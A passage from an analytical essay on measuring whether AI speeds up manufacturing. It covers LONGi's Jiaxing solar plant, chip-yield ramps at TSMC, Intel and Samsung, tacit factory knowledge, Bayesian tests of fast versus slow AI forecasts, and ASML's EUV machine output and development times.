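However, that would tell us more about research than about manufacturing. IEA PVPS, a research programme of the International Energy Agency, reports that Chinese laboratories reached 35% efficiency in 2025 with cells that stack a second material on silicon, while mass-produced TOPCon cells averaged 25.7%. If AI speeds up solar research, laboratory records should rise first, while if it speeds up factory work, the time between a laboratory record and mass production should shrink.

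### LONGi's plant in Jiaxing

A single factory that has adopted AI heavily might reveal more than the whole industry. The best-known example in solar is LONGi's Jiaxing plant, which joined the Global Lighthouse Network, a group of factories chosen as models of digital manufacturing, in December 2023. The plant had introduced more than 30 uses of AI, data analysis and related technology. Within one year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Factories of the Future Show How to Apply AI to Benefit People* (2023), it reduced

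- manufacturing cost per unit by 28%
- yield loss by 43%
- production lead time by 84%

It also used 20% less energy.

Two of these figures are less impressive than they look. The Forum doesn't give the original yield loss. If 2% of panels were faulty before, a 43% reduction would leave 1.1% faulty, and the factory would get only 0.9% more good panels from the same materials. GreentechLead's *LONGi reveals Lighthouse Project expanding intelligent manufacturing* reported the reduction as a 43% increase in "product quality reliability", which sounds much larger. Lead time can also fall a lot without output rising. If an order takes ten days and spends nine of them waiting, better scheduling could remove most of the delay while the machines run as before.

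The 28% cut in cost would matter much more, but it is hard to interpret. The Forum says an independent panel of experts selects the factories, but it doesn't explain who measured the savings or which costs they include. The consultancy McKinsey co-founded the network, and five of the seven companies the Forum names as advisory board members had factories among those honoured that day. All of the factories report improvements, as one would expect, since nobody would choose a factory as a model if its project had failed.

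There is also no comparison group. LONGi opened the Jiaxing base in 2020, according to a company announcement carried by AAP, so its staff were probably still learning to run it. New plants improve quickly with or without AI. If a similar plant without AI had cut its costs by 20% in the same year, the project would have lowered Jiaxing's costs by only 10% (0.72/0.80 = 0.90). Even that 10% would not be the effect of AI alone, because the project also included sensors, computer models of the factory and other changes.

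LONGi's later results make a large and lasting advantage unlikely. By October 2026, panel prices were close to most manufacturers' cash costs, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026). A company with costs 28% below its competitors' should make a good profit at such prices, yet LONGi still lost 1.1 billion yuan in one quarter, according to Hammer's *54 Prozent weniger Zubau*. Competitors may have made the same savings, or the gains at Jiaxing may have been too small to matter for the whole company.

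Outsiders could not have recognised Jiaxing's claimed saving from prices, even if every solar factory had matched it in one year and passed all of it on to customers. Prices would have fallen 28%, to about 21% below the curve, which is well within the normal range.

### Introducing AI one group of lines at a time

LONGi could have learned much more by introducing the same technology in a different order. The Jiaxing base has 51 production lines. Suppose LONGi picks 48 that make similar panels, divides them by lot into four groups of 12, and gives another group the AI system every three months. In the first three months, it can compare 12 lines that have AI with 36 that are still waiting:

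effect of AI = (change on lines with AI) − (change on waiting lines).

If yield loss falls from 2.0% to 1.5% on the lines with AI and from 2.0% to 1.8% on the others, AI has reduced it by 0.3 percentage points. Looking only at the lines with AI would give a reduction of 0.5 points. Cheaper silver, a new manager or growing experience would affect both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

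This design is called staggered introduction. Its precision depends mainly on the number of lines, because panels from the same line tend to share the same faults. If the change in yield loss typically varies by 0.2 points from line to line, comparing 12 lines with 36 gives a margin of error of about 0.13 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.3 points. With one line in each group, the margin would be about 0.55 points, too large to detect the same effect however many panels the two lines made.

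Managers may also find staggered introduction easier to accept than a trial in which some people never get AI. Many of the programmers in METR's second trial avoided tasks they might have to do without AI, but with staggered introduction every line gets the system within a year. Companies often introduce new equipment gradually anyway, so the main extra work is drawing lots and keeping good records.

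The biggest problem is that knowledge spreads between lines. If AI finds out why cells crack on one line, engineers will fix the same fault on the lines still waiting for AI, and the comparison will understate the benefit. LONGi could reduce this problem by assigning AI to whole factories instead of single lines, but Jiaxing has only three factories. A group of companies with many similar plants could run this comparison better. pv Europe reports that LONGi wanted the project partly to make production consistent across its sites, which would also make those sites easier to compare.

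The company would need to choose its measures in advance and publish the results even if AI made no difference. Good panels per running hour, materials per panel and labor hours per panel would all be useful, and none of them depends directly on the price war.

A single trial would measure only uplift. To look for acceleration, the company could repeat the trial with each major new version of the AI system and check whether the gains come faster. Each time, it would keep some lines on the old version for a few months. Yield loss would soon stop being a useful measure, because a line that loses only 1% of its panels can gain at most about 1% in output by eliminating faults. Working hours and machine downtime leave more room for improvement.

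## Yield in the most advanced chip factories

Yield has much more room to rise in a chip factory than in a solar plant. A good solar line loses one or two panels in a hundred, while a factory that has just started a new chip process may throw away most of the large chips it makes. Its engineers then spend a year or two finding out why. If AI helps them find the causes sooner, it should shorten the ramp, the period in which a factory brings a new process from first wafers to high yield and full volume.

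### How a factory makes an advanced chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing, on its surface layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive chemical, shine light through a mask that carries the pattern, wash away part of the chemical, and etch the film this uncovers. Other machines add impurities that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. Once the transistors are in place, the factory repeats much of this to add more than a dozen layers of metal wiring. It then tests the chips, cuts up the wafer and packages the chips that work.

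The most advanced processes have more than a thousand steps. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer, so a wafer with 80 layers at 1.3 days each spends 104 days in the factory. The wafer spends much of that time waiting, because many batches share the same machines and each batch returns to some of them dozens of times. Better scheduling can shorten the waits, but not the processing steps themselves, such as growing a film.

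The number of steps also explains why yield starts low. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged, only 37% survive them all. At 99.99% per step, 90% survive. Some faults are random, such as a wire broken by a speck of dust. Others are systematic, such as a shape that prints badly in the same place on every chip. When a process is new, engineers haven't yet found most of the systematic faults.

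The newest generation is the 2-nanometre class, a label that no longer describes the size of any particular part. TSMC's version is called N2, Intel's is 18A and Samsung's is SF2. Jacobs explains in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, completely surrounds the channel the current flows through. Samsung had already switched to this design in 2022.

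### Why a yield figure needs a chip size

If defects land on a wafer at random, then

yield = e^(−area × defect density),

where area is the size of the chip in square centimetres and defect density is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Multiplying the two gives the average number of defects per chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none.

| Chip | Chips per wafer, roughly | Yield at 0.10 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.05 | Extra working chips from halving the defects |
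| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cm², like a phone processor | 640 | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 8 cm², like a large AI chip | 65 | 45% | 67% | 49% |

A factory with 0.10 defects per square centimetre could therefore truthfully report a yield of 90% for a small chip or 45% for a large one. Similarly, a rumoured yield of 70% could mean 0.36 defects per square centimetre if the chip is small or 0.045 if it is large.

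In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that A14, the generation after N2, had reached a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit test memory. If this tiny memory covers 0.1 cm², a 90% yield means about one defect per cm², and at that density only about one 8 cm² chip in 4,600 would work. The yield isn't bad for a process two years from volume production, but it is very little help in predicting how soon A14 will produce large AI chips.

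The formula underestimates yield for large chips because real defects tend to cluster, and clustered defects ruin fewer chips than the same number scattered at random. Designers also build in spare circuits, so a company can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest of the chip. This raises yield without any improvement in the factory. Defect density on an unchanged test design is therefore a better measure of a factory's progress than the yield of its current products.

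The last column of the table matters most to AI companies. Halving defects to 0.05 per square centimetre gives them 49% more large chips from the same wafers. Removing every remaining defect would add only another 49%, bringing yield to 100%, so gains in yield can't keep accelerating the way gains in algorithms might. However, factories could reach high yield faster with each new process.

### Learning during a ramp

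Engineers raise yield by running wafers, inspecting and testing them, tracing the defects to a machine or a pattern, changing the process, and running more wafers to see whether the change worked. At 104 days per wafer, a factory can repeat this cycle about 3.5 times a year.

Engineers sometimes shorten this wait by inspecting wafers partway through, running short experiments with only a few layers, and letting urgent batches skip the queues. They also start new wafers every day, so many experiments overlap. But some faults appear only when a finished chip runs, so finding them takes a full loop and confirming the repair takes another.

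In a simple model of how AI could help, defect density has to fall from 0.40 to 0.10, and each loop removes 20% of the remaining defects. That takes about six loops, or 21 months. If AI shortened every loop by 20% and changed nothing else, the ramp would take 17 months. If AI instead helped engineers find twice as many causes, so that each loop removed 40% of the remaining defects, the ramp would take nine months.

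The second kind of help is also easier for AI to provide, because comparing test results, inspection images and machine records is computer work, which AI is already good at. But making the wafers is physical work, so even a perfect analyst would need one loop to expose the hidden faults and another to check the repairs, which together take about seven months.

Companies that sell to chip factories describe their AI tools in similar terms. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Joseph Ervin of Lam Research, which makes chip machinery, says the key to ramping up quickly is solving several defect problems at once. Lam sells a "digital twin", a computer model of the process in which engineers can test many changes before they run a wafer. Laura Matz of Merck KGaA, which supplies materials, says initial estimates show that its algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed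 to optimise a material. She adds that nobody knows whether a new material works until a factory has fully processed it. Using half as many wafers would save money and machine time, but each wafer would still take as long to process.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured how fast chipmakers learned across seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20% on average each time a firm's cumulative output doubled, somewhat less than the 26% for solar panel prices. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. Experience with one generation helped only a little with the next.

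If learning depends on cumulative output, a company can raise its yield sooner just by running more wafers. A company that opens four factories at once instead of one would reach each doubling of cumulative output in about a quarter of the time, so its yield would rise much faster even though its engineers learn no more from each wafer. Anyone looking for an effect of AI should therefore plot defect density against the number of wafers run as well as against time.

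*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) gives more reason to expect an effect. It found that yields rose because engineers deliberately worked on problems, not automatically as production volume grew. Factories also lost some knowledge when they moved a process from development to manufacturing. When a factory introduced a new process, its older ones improved more slowly because the new one drew away scarce engineers.

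If engineers' time is what limits learning, AI that does part of their analysis should shorten ramps. Older processes should also no longer suffer when a new one arrives, because there would be enough analysis for both. A chipmaker could check for this second effect in its existing records, and more wafers on the new process wouldn't produce it.

### What TSMC, Intel and Samsung have said

In April 2025, TSMC showed a chart in which N2 had fewer defects than its three previous generations, N3, N5 and N7, had at the same stage, two quarters before mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. A year later, TSMC said that N2's yield was still improving faster than N3's had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) and Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). Wei called the yield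 "good" shortly before production began and again in October 2026, but gave no number either time.

This progress is probably real, since TSMC's customers would notice if it weren't, but AI agents are unlikely to have caused it. N2 was already ahead in the spring of 2025, when AI was still slowing down experienced programmers in METR's trial. TSMC also had more wafers to learn from with N2. Jacobs reports that the company prepared two sites at the same time and began with both phone chips and larger processors, whereas it usually starts with phone chips. Five factories were due to ramp N2 in 2026, a record for TSMC. N3 was also easy to beat, because TSMC soon replaced the first version of N3 with a simpler one.

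Sales are a crude check on these statements. N2 went from 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Total revenue also grew, so N2 revenue roughly tripled. N3 made a similar jump, from 6% in the third quarter of 2023, also three quarters after its volume production began, to 15% in the next quarter.

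A new process lowers the profit margin because the factory pays for machines and wafers before it gets many good chips from them. TSMC expected N2 to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of 2026, the same reduction it had forecast for N3 in 2024. This similarity makes a very large improvement in learning hard to believe, but a modest one is still possible because prices, demand and the size of each ramp also affect margins.

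Intel has disclosed more about its yields, partly because it has more to prove. In 2024 its then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, put 18A's defect density below 0.40 defects per cm². At 0.40, 67% of 1 cm² chips would work, but only 4% of 8 cm² chips. In late 2025 the company said that yield was improving by about 7% a month, which could mean 7% of the current yield or seven percentage points. Starting from 40%, yield would reach 60% after six months in the first case and 82% in the second.

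By October 2026, Intel had cut 18A's costs by 40% (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) reports that Intel credits higher yields and shorter production times for its factories' better results. Yield would have had to rise by two thirds, for example from 45% to 75%, to lower the cost of each working chip by 40% on its own. Some of the saving probably came from higher volume, since a busier factory spreads the cost of its machines over more wafers, and Intel (2026) reports 58% more revenue from its factories than a year earlier.

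Defect density on 14A, Intel's next process, was falling faster than the company expected, and its chief financial officer said "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Intel began making 22-nanometre chips around 2011, so by the company's own account, 14A is doing about as well as a process its engineers brought into production without modern AI. 14A looks exceptional mainly because several of the processes in between went badly.

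Samsung announced in January 2026 that it had started mass production of its first 2-nanometre chips. It did not give a yield.

Most publicly reported yield percentages come from leaks. Korean press reports in 2025 put Samsung's 2-nanometre yield between 30% and 60%, usually for a phone processor. A 50% yield on a 1 cm² chip would imply 0.69 defects per square centimetre, and at that density fewer than one 8 cm² chip in 200 would work. *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reports that one TSMC plant had reached 20,000 N2 wafers a month, which measures volume, not yield. Leaks rarely include a chip size or measurement date, and their sources may be suppliers, rivals or customers negotiating a price. They can help distinguish a troubled process from a healthy one, but are much too vague to show whether engineers learn 20% faster than they did on the previous generation.

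### Measured effects of AI in factories

Chip factories have used statistical software to find faults for decades, so newer AI should be judged by how much it adds to that. Nearly all the published assessments come from companies that sell the newer AI. *From Hype to Impact*, a paper Porsche Consulting wrote with the industry association SEMI, collects several. Its other contributors include Flexciton, which sells scheduling software, and Critical Manufacturing, which sells the software that runs factories.

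| Use of AI | Reported effect | Who reports it | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling | 9% more wafers, 15% more useful time per operator | SEMI and Porsche Consulting | Results at factories that adopted it |
| Predicting machine failures | Up to 40% less unplanned downtime | Applied Materials, which makes the machines | Best case |
| Finding the causes of defects | Gains of several percentage points | Applied Materials | Results, without details |
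| Process control | Up to 30% higher yield | Porsche Consulting | Prediction |
| Testing new products virtually | 32 months to market instead of 51 | Porsche Consulting | Estimate |

The 9% figure is the most useful of these because it measures output and comes from factories that already use the software. It is also the size of gain one would expect from an ordinary good tool. Gaining 9% from every new version of the scheduler would be more significant, but the gains from shortening queues end once the queues are gone.

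If unexpected failures idle machines 5% of the time, cutting that downtime by 40% gives them only about 2% more running time. This raises the factory's output only if the extra time is on the machines that limit production.

A yield gain of 30% is possible only in a factory with poor yield, since a process at 90% would end up at 117%. Elsewhere in the same paper, Porsche Consulting expects yield and machine uptime to improve by up to 20%. Its 19-month reduction in time to market relies on replacing physical tests with simulation, but it also calls physical tests indispensable. Some of them run for thousands of hours, and using AI to analyse the results would not shorten a 3,000-hour test, which takes about four months.

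The largest speed-ups are in computation. Light blurs and bends at such small scales, so the pattern on a mask has to differ from the one the factory wants on the wafer, and calculating the corrections takes an enormous amount of computing. Nvidia announced in 2023 that its cuLitho software could do this about 40 times as fast, cutting the work on one mask from two weeks to a night. A year later it said that TSMC was putting the software into production and that generative AI had doubled the speed again. Most of the combined gain came from moving the calculation to Nvidia's graphics chips rather than from AI.

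Nvidia also reports that its software makes simulations of transistors and process steps run 20 to 100 times as fast, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Such figures are weak evidence of how quickly a factory can ramp up, because a factory prepares a mask once and then uses it on thousands of wafers. A two-week saving comes only once for each new or corrected mask, and each wafer still takes 104 days.

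None of these results compares a ramp that used AI with one that didn't. A chipmaker could make that comparison by introducing AI in some factories before others, the same approach that would suit solar factories. TSMC's five N2 factories were a good opportunity, because they all run the same process and TSMC could have compared how many defects each factory removed per thousand wafers.

### Are the hardest processes worth watching?

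The difficulty of chipmaking may delay any effect of AI, but it also makes a result more informative. Many people who expect slow growth argue that the physical world will hold AI back. Chipmaking is a strong test of that argument because it takes a thousand steps over several months and depends on chemistry, machinery and experienced staff. If a ramp that used to take two years took six months, they could not dismiss the result as just another benchmark score.

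Advanced chip factories are also part of the feedback loop, because a faster ramp at TSMC would directly give AI companies more compute. A faster solar factory would show only that AI can improve manufacturing. But shortages at other steps can limit the gain from better chip production. Wei said in July that packaging, which joins finished chips to memory and wiring, was so short of capacity that it limited his customers' growth. If a factory doubled its yield during such a shortage, the extra chips might just wait to be packaged.

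Chipmakers also have long records, so few other industries could describe normal progress as precisely. Irwin and Klenow's data begin in 1974, and TSMC can plot the defect curves of four generations on a single chart.

But there are only four earlier curves to compare with A14's, from the generations that TSMC brought into volume production in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025. A14 is due in 2028. If ramp times typically vary by 20% between generations, the 95% prediction interval for the fifth ramp extends about 71% either side of the average of the first four. A14 would therefore have to ramp in less than a third of the usual time to stand out clearly. Comparing several factories, or defects per wafer, would make it possible to detect much smaller changes, but only TSMC has those data.

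The generations also differ in how hard they are to bring up. N2 introduced a new type of transistor, which A14 keeps, so A14 should be easier to bring up than N2 was, with or without AI. An unusually quick ramp may also follow from a cautious design that reuses most of the previous process. A16, a process related to N2, moves the power supply to the back of the wafer, and Semiconductor Engineering notes that TSMC now shows it in 2027 instead of late 2026. A delay like that may reflect customers' plans, a technical problem or both, so it should not count as evidence against AI.

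A more serious problem is that any effect would come late. Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". Engineers made many of the important decisions about A14 before AI agents could do much. AI could still help with the ramp at the end, but cutting it from 21 months to nine would shorten a six-year project to five years, a speed-up of only 1.2 times.

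The fast forecast predicts that AI will speed up software before it affects factories. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra expects physical automation to complete the feedback loop in AI development within a year or two after AI outperforms experts at remote computer work. On this view, chip factories would change late and then very quickly, so anyone who waited for them to change would get little warning.

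### Tacit knowledge

Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is not written down. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings on a certain machine prevent a certain fault.

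Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AI may be able to rediscover it by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes. Training AI on this knowledge is already plausible for anything that sensors record, but less so for what a technician notices by ear or remembers from an accident ten years ago. Even the recorded data are poorly organised. Porsche Consulting mentions that Intel's factories have more than 2,700 systems whose data would need harmonising.

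Her second reply depends on how quickly AI can experiment, and so on how long each experiment takes. A coding agent can try a hundred changes in an afternoon and undo them all, but a bad change in a chip factory can ruin months of work on wafers, which is why engineers review changes so carefully. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI companies could go only so fast while people did the managing, approving and reviewing, and the same is presumably true of chip factories. A chipmaker could therefore track the share of process changes that AI proposes, and the share that go ahead without an engineer's approval. Both shares might start to rise years before a ramp got any shorter, although they would measure trust in AI more directly than they would measure its results.

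Lee doubts that automation would make a factory much faster, since machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra mostly agrees about a single factory but thinks the larger gain would come from building more factories. Every new factory needs experienced people, who are scarce. If AI could hold and pass on what they know, a chipmaker should be able to start a plant in a new country almost as smoothly as at home.

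TSMC's estimates of how much its factories outside Taiwan will lower its gross margin are a rough measure of missing know-how. In July the company expected a reduction of 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October TSMC put the effect for 2026 at nearly 2 points, but still expected 3 to 4 in the coming years as more American plants started up. The new plant's wages, construction costs and small scale account for part of the reduction. But if AI were about to make expertise easy to copy, TSMC would have reason to expect the reduction to shrink, and it instead expects it to grow. Its second Arizona factory is also only slightly ahead of schedule.

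Cotra would like someone to find out how automated TSMC is today, then map the whole AI production stack and count the people it still needs. She guesses there are tens of millions. Counting them would be slow and laborious, but the number could fall steadily for years before output changed, which would make it an earlier indicator than yield. It could also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI, since ordinary factory robots have been replacing people for decades.

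### Why a positive result would count for more

Suppose someone gives the fast forecast a 20% chance and decides to watch for an early speed-up in chip factories. They might define it as a ramp, completed before 2030, that reaches a fixed defect density in half the usual time and with half the usual number of wafers. This is unlikely to happen so soon even if the fast forecast is right, so they give it a 10% chance in that case. If the slow forecast is right, it could happen only through luck or an unusually easy process, so they give it a 2% chance.

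Seeing the speed-up multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 0.10/0.02, or 5, which raises the probability from 20% to 56%. Not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.98, which lowers the probability from 20% to 19%. An ordinary ramp in 2027 or 2028 is therefore very weak evidence against the hypothesis, and it doesn't support the hypothesis either.

However, the chance of seeing the informative result, an early speed-up, is only 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036 on these numbers, or about 1 in 28. That would hardly justify an expensive study, but it does justify asking chipmakers to keep figures they already collect in a form that people can compare later.

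The calculation is sensitive to the rate of false alarms. The second row of the table assumes a 6% chance that, under the slow forecast, more factories or a simpler process would produce the same speed-up. The third row is for a test in the mid-2030s, when AI would have been doing most of the engineers' computer work for several years under the fast forecast. All the probabilities are illustrative.

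| Test | Chance of a speed-up if the fast forecast is right | Chance if the slow forecast is right | 20% becomes, if it appears | 20% becomes, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 10% | 2% | 56% | 19% |
| Before 2030, with more false alarms | 10% | 6% | 29% | 19% |
| Mid-2030s | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |

The first two rows differ in whether they control for the number of wafers and the difficulty of the process. Controlling for both nearly doubles how much an observer can conclude from the same short ramp. An ordinary ramp is real evidence for the slow forecast only in the last row. A14 will reach volume production in 2028 and probably finish its ramp around 2030, which is too early to provide that evidence.

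## Output of the machines that print chips

Advanced chip factories depend on machines that print patterns onto wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. Chipmakers keep their defect densities secret, but ASML publishes how many wafers its machines can print in an hour, how many machines it sells and how much it spends on research. Outsiders can therefore track this part of AI production much more easily than the factories it supplies.

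### How the machines work and who can build them

Inside the machine, lasers hit tiny droplets of molten tin in a vacuum chamber and turn them into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors made by the German company Zeiss direct the light to the mask and project a smaller copy of its pattern onto the wafer. The finest detail the machine can print is

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture,

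where numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and *k*₁ covers other improvements to the process. Older machines, which still print most of a chip's layers, use light of 193 nanometres or longer. The standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.33. A newer type, called High-NA, has 0.55, so it can print features 40% smaller if *k*₁ stays the same.

ASML's competitors have to master many difficult technologies at once. ASML has spent 25 years developing its light source, and it spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. Jacobs, in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*, reports that the American start-ups Substrate and xLight have attracted hundreds of millions of dollars to develop rival tools, and that China is developing its own.

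ASML also depends on its 5,100 suppliers, from which it buys about 80% of its materials and parts. A machine needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits production. If Zeiss could make mirrors for only 80 machines in a year, ASML could not deliver 100, even if AI helped it assemble them twice as fast. For AI to speed up production of these machines, it would have to speed up the suppliers too.

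### Eight per cent a year

The table shows how fast ASML's main public figures have changed and what the company plans. The wafers-per-hour figures start in 2021, when ASML began shipping the older of the two models.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change per year | ASML's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers per hour, standard EUV machine | 160 (2021) | 220 (2025) | +8% | 330 around 2030, or +8% a year |
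| Energy used per wafer pass | 100 (2018, as an index) | 43 (2025) | −11% | 30–40% less in 5 to 10 years, or −4% to −10% a year |
| EUV machines sold, both types | 44 (2024) | 48 (2025) | +9% | About 65 standard machines in 2026 |
| Research and development spending | €2.0 billion (2019) | €4.7 billion (2025) | +15% | About €1.2 billion a quarter in 2026 |

ASML plans to increase its machines' output at the same rate as in the past. At twice that rate, they would reach 330 wafers an hour in 2028 instead of 2030.

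This comparison depends on which speed one uses for the current model. In the same annual report, ASML's product description gives 220 wafers an hour, while its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gives 230. With 220, growth looks steady, but with 230 it slows from 9.5% a year in the past to a planned 7.5%. These figures are also specifications, and a factory whose light-sensitive coating needs more light will print fewer wafers.

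ASML's latest result at first appears to break with this trend. In April 2025, its engineers ran a light source at 1,000 watts, compared with 600 watts for the best source in a factory. The company gave details in February 2026. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, expects machines could eventually print 400 to 500 wafers an hour. According to Evertiq (2026), ASML's Michael Purvis said the source was "not a parlour trick" and could sustain this power under the conditions customers require.

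However, Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* points out that ASML had already planned to reach 330 wafers an hour by around 2030, which requires a source of about 1,000 watts. The result therefore makes it more likely that ASML will keep to its existing schedule, but it is not evidence that the company has sped up.

Power alone also won't be enough to reach 330 wafers an hour. At 220 wafers an hour, the machine spends about 16.4 seconds on each wafer. Suppose it exposes the wafer for 12 of those seconds and spends the rest moving and aligning it. A 1,000-watt source would cut the exposure to 7.2 seconds, and the machine would print about 310 wafers an hour. ASML would also have to speed up the moving parts to reach 330.

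### More machines and higher prices

Chipmakers can print more wafers by buying more machines as well as better ones, and at present the number of machines matters more. ASML sold 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. With both increases, it could make about 110 machines in 2028, 2.5 times as many as it sold in 2025. If the machines also improved by 8% a year, each one made in 2028 would print about 1.3 times as many wafers as one made in 2025.

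ASML attributes this expansion to its customers' investment in AI, which can grow under either forecast. Shipment figures would be more informative if ASML also reported how many hours of human labour it took to build each machine, because that number should fall sharply if AI and robots were starting to do the work.

Revenue is a worse guide to output than the number of machines. ASML's EUV revenue rose by 39% in 2025, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, while the number of machines rose by only 9%, so revenue per machine rose by about 27%. Part of that increase came from a better model sold at a correspondingly higher price, and part from High-NA machines, which cost around €350 million each, compared with €170–200 million for a standard machine, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*.

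In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). The average price could keep rising without any technical progress. *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026) describes ASML's plans to charge for more than the additional wafers a machine can print, which have reportedly displeased TSMC.

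Counts of machines also have problems. ASML's total sales of lithography machines fell from 418 to 327 in 2025 because customers bought fewer of the simpler types. Counts also leave out upgrades to machines already in factories. If an upgrade lets a machine print 10% more wafers, upgrading ten machines adds as much capacity as one new machine. ASML did so many upgrades in 2025 that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from new machines to services, according to ASML's *Financial performance*.

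Delivery times mainly show how far demand exceeds supply, so they would shorten if investors lost interest in AI, even if the machines stayed the same. At the end of 2025, ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, which would take about 14 months to fill at that year's sales rate of €32.7 billion. ASML (2026) reported €28.0 billion of new orders that year. By October 2026, some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, and ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

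### Why AI chips can multiply faster than machines

The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than any figure in ASML's accounts. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months.

This is possible because AI chips were at first a small part of what advanced factories make. If a factory raises their share of its wafers from 5% to 10% and makes fewer phone processors, its output of AI chips doubles without any new machines. Each new generation of chip also does more calculations, which raises computing power further. Computing power can therefore grow very fast when AI customers outbid phone makers for wafers, even if nobody in the factory uses AI.

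Such growth is limited because once AI chips use half of a factory's wafers, dropping other products can double their number only once more. Growth in AI computing power should then fall towards the combined growth of factory capacity and chip performance. If it stayed above threefold a year for several years after AI chips' share of wafers levelled off, that would be much better evidence of acceleration than the growth so far. An observer would need to know that share as well as how many chips companies sell.

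### Time needed for the next machine

ASML's development time for a new machine is the figure most relevant to AI R&D automation, because it depends more on engineers' work than on customers' budgets. It is also the hardest figure to improve. ASML released its first High-NA machine at full specification after almost ten years of work, and it expects chipmakers to start using High-NA machines for volume production in 2027.

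Some customers told ASML that High-NA was more mature than standard EUV had been at the same stage. This is a small sign of faster development, but ASML designed the two types to share as many parts as possible, and a second type of EUV machine should be easier to develop than the first even without AI.

The 1,000-watt source offers a cleaner test because ASML set its target date before AI agents could do much engineering. If the machine appears in 2030, about five years will have passed since the demonstration. In that time ASML has to finish a new laser system and a new droplet generator, remove more tin debris, and build mirrors that reflect more of the light. Other companies must develop new coatings for the wafers and new protective covers for the masks. AI can help design all of these, but people still have to build them and run them for long periods to see what breaks. If design takes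 two of the five years and AI halves that time, the machine will arrive one year early, a speed-up of 1.25 times.

Even if a machine came in 2028, AI might not be the reason. ASML has customers waiting, so it has good reason to put more engineers on the project. It could also deliver early machines that fall short of the specification and upgrade them later, as it did with its current model. A fair comparison would use the date when a machine meets its full specification in a customer's factory and the number of engineer-years that took.

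### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

Engineer-years matter because steady progress in chips has required ever more research. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared this progress with the effort behind it. They divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers, and then calculated

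research productivity = (yearly growth in transistor density) / (effective number of researchers).

Transistor density grew by roughly 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose to 18 times its 1971 level. Research productivity therefore fell to one eighteenth of what it had been, halving about every ten years. The decline would not have been visible from transistor counts alone. The growth equation for research gives this result when ideas get harder to find and companies hire enough people to make up for it.

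This history makes an early effect of AI easy to miss. If AI let chip companies do twice as much research, that would offset about ten years of declining research productivity. Companies might use AI to keep Moore's law going without hiring more researchers, in which case transistor counts would grow at their usual rate. The table shows what different outcomes would look like after five years if research productivity would otherwise have kept falling at its old rate.

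| Research effort after five years | Growth in density | Research productivity | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up 40% | 35% a year | Down 29% | Nothing |
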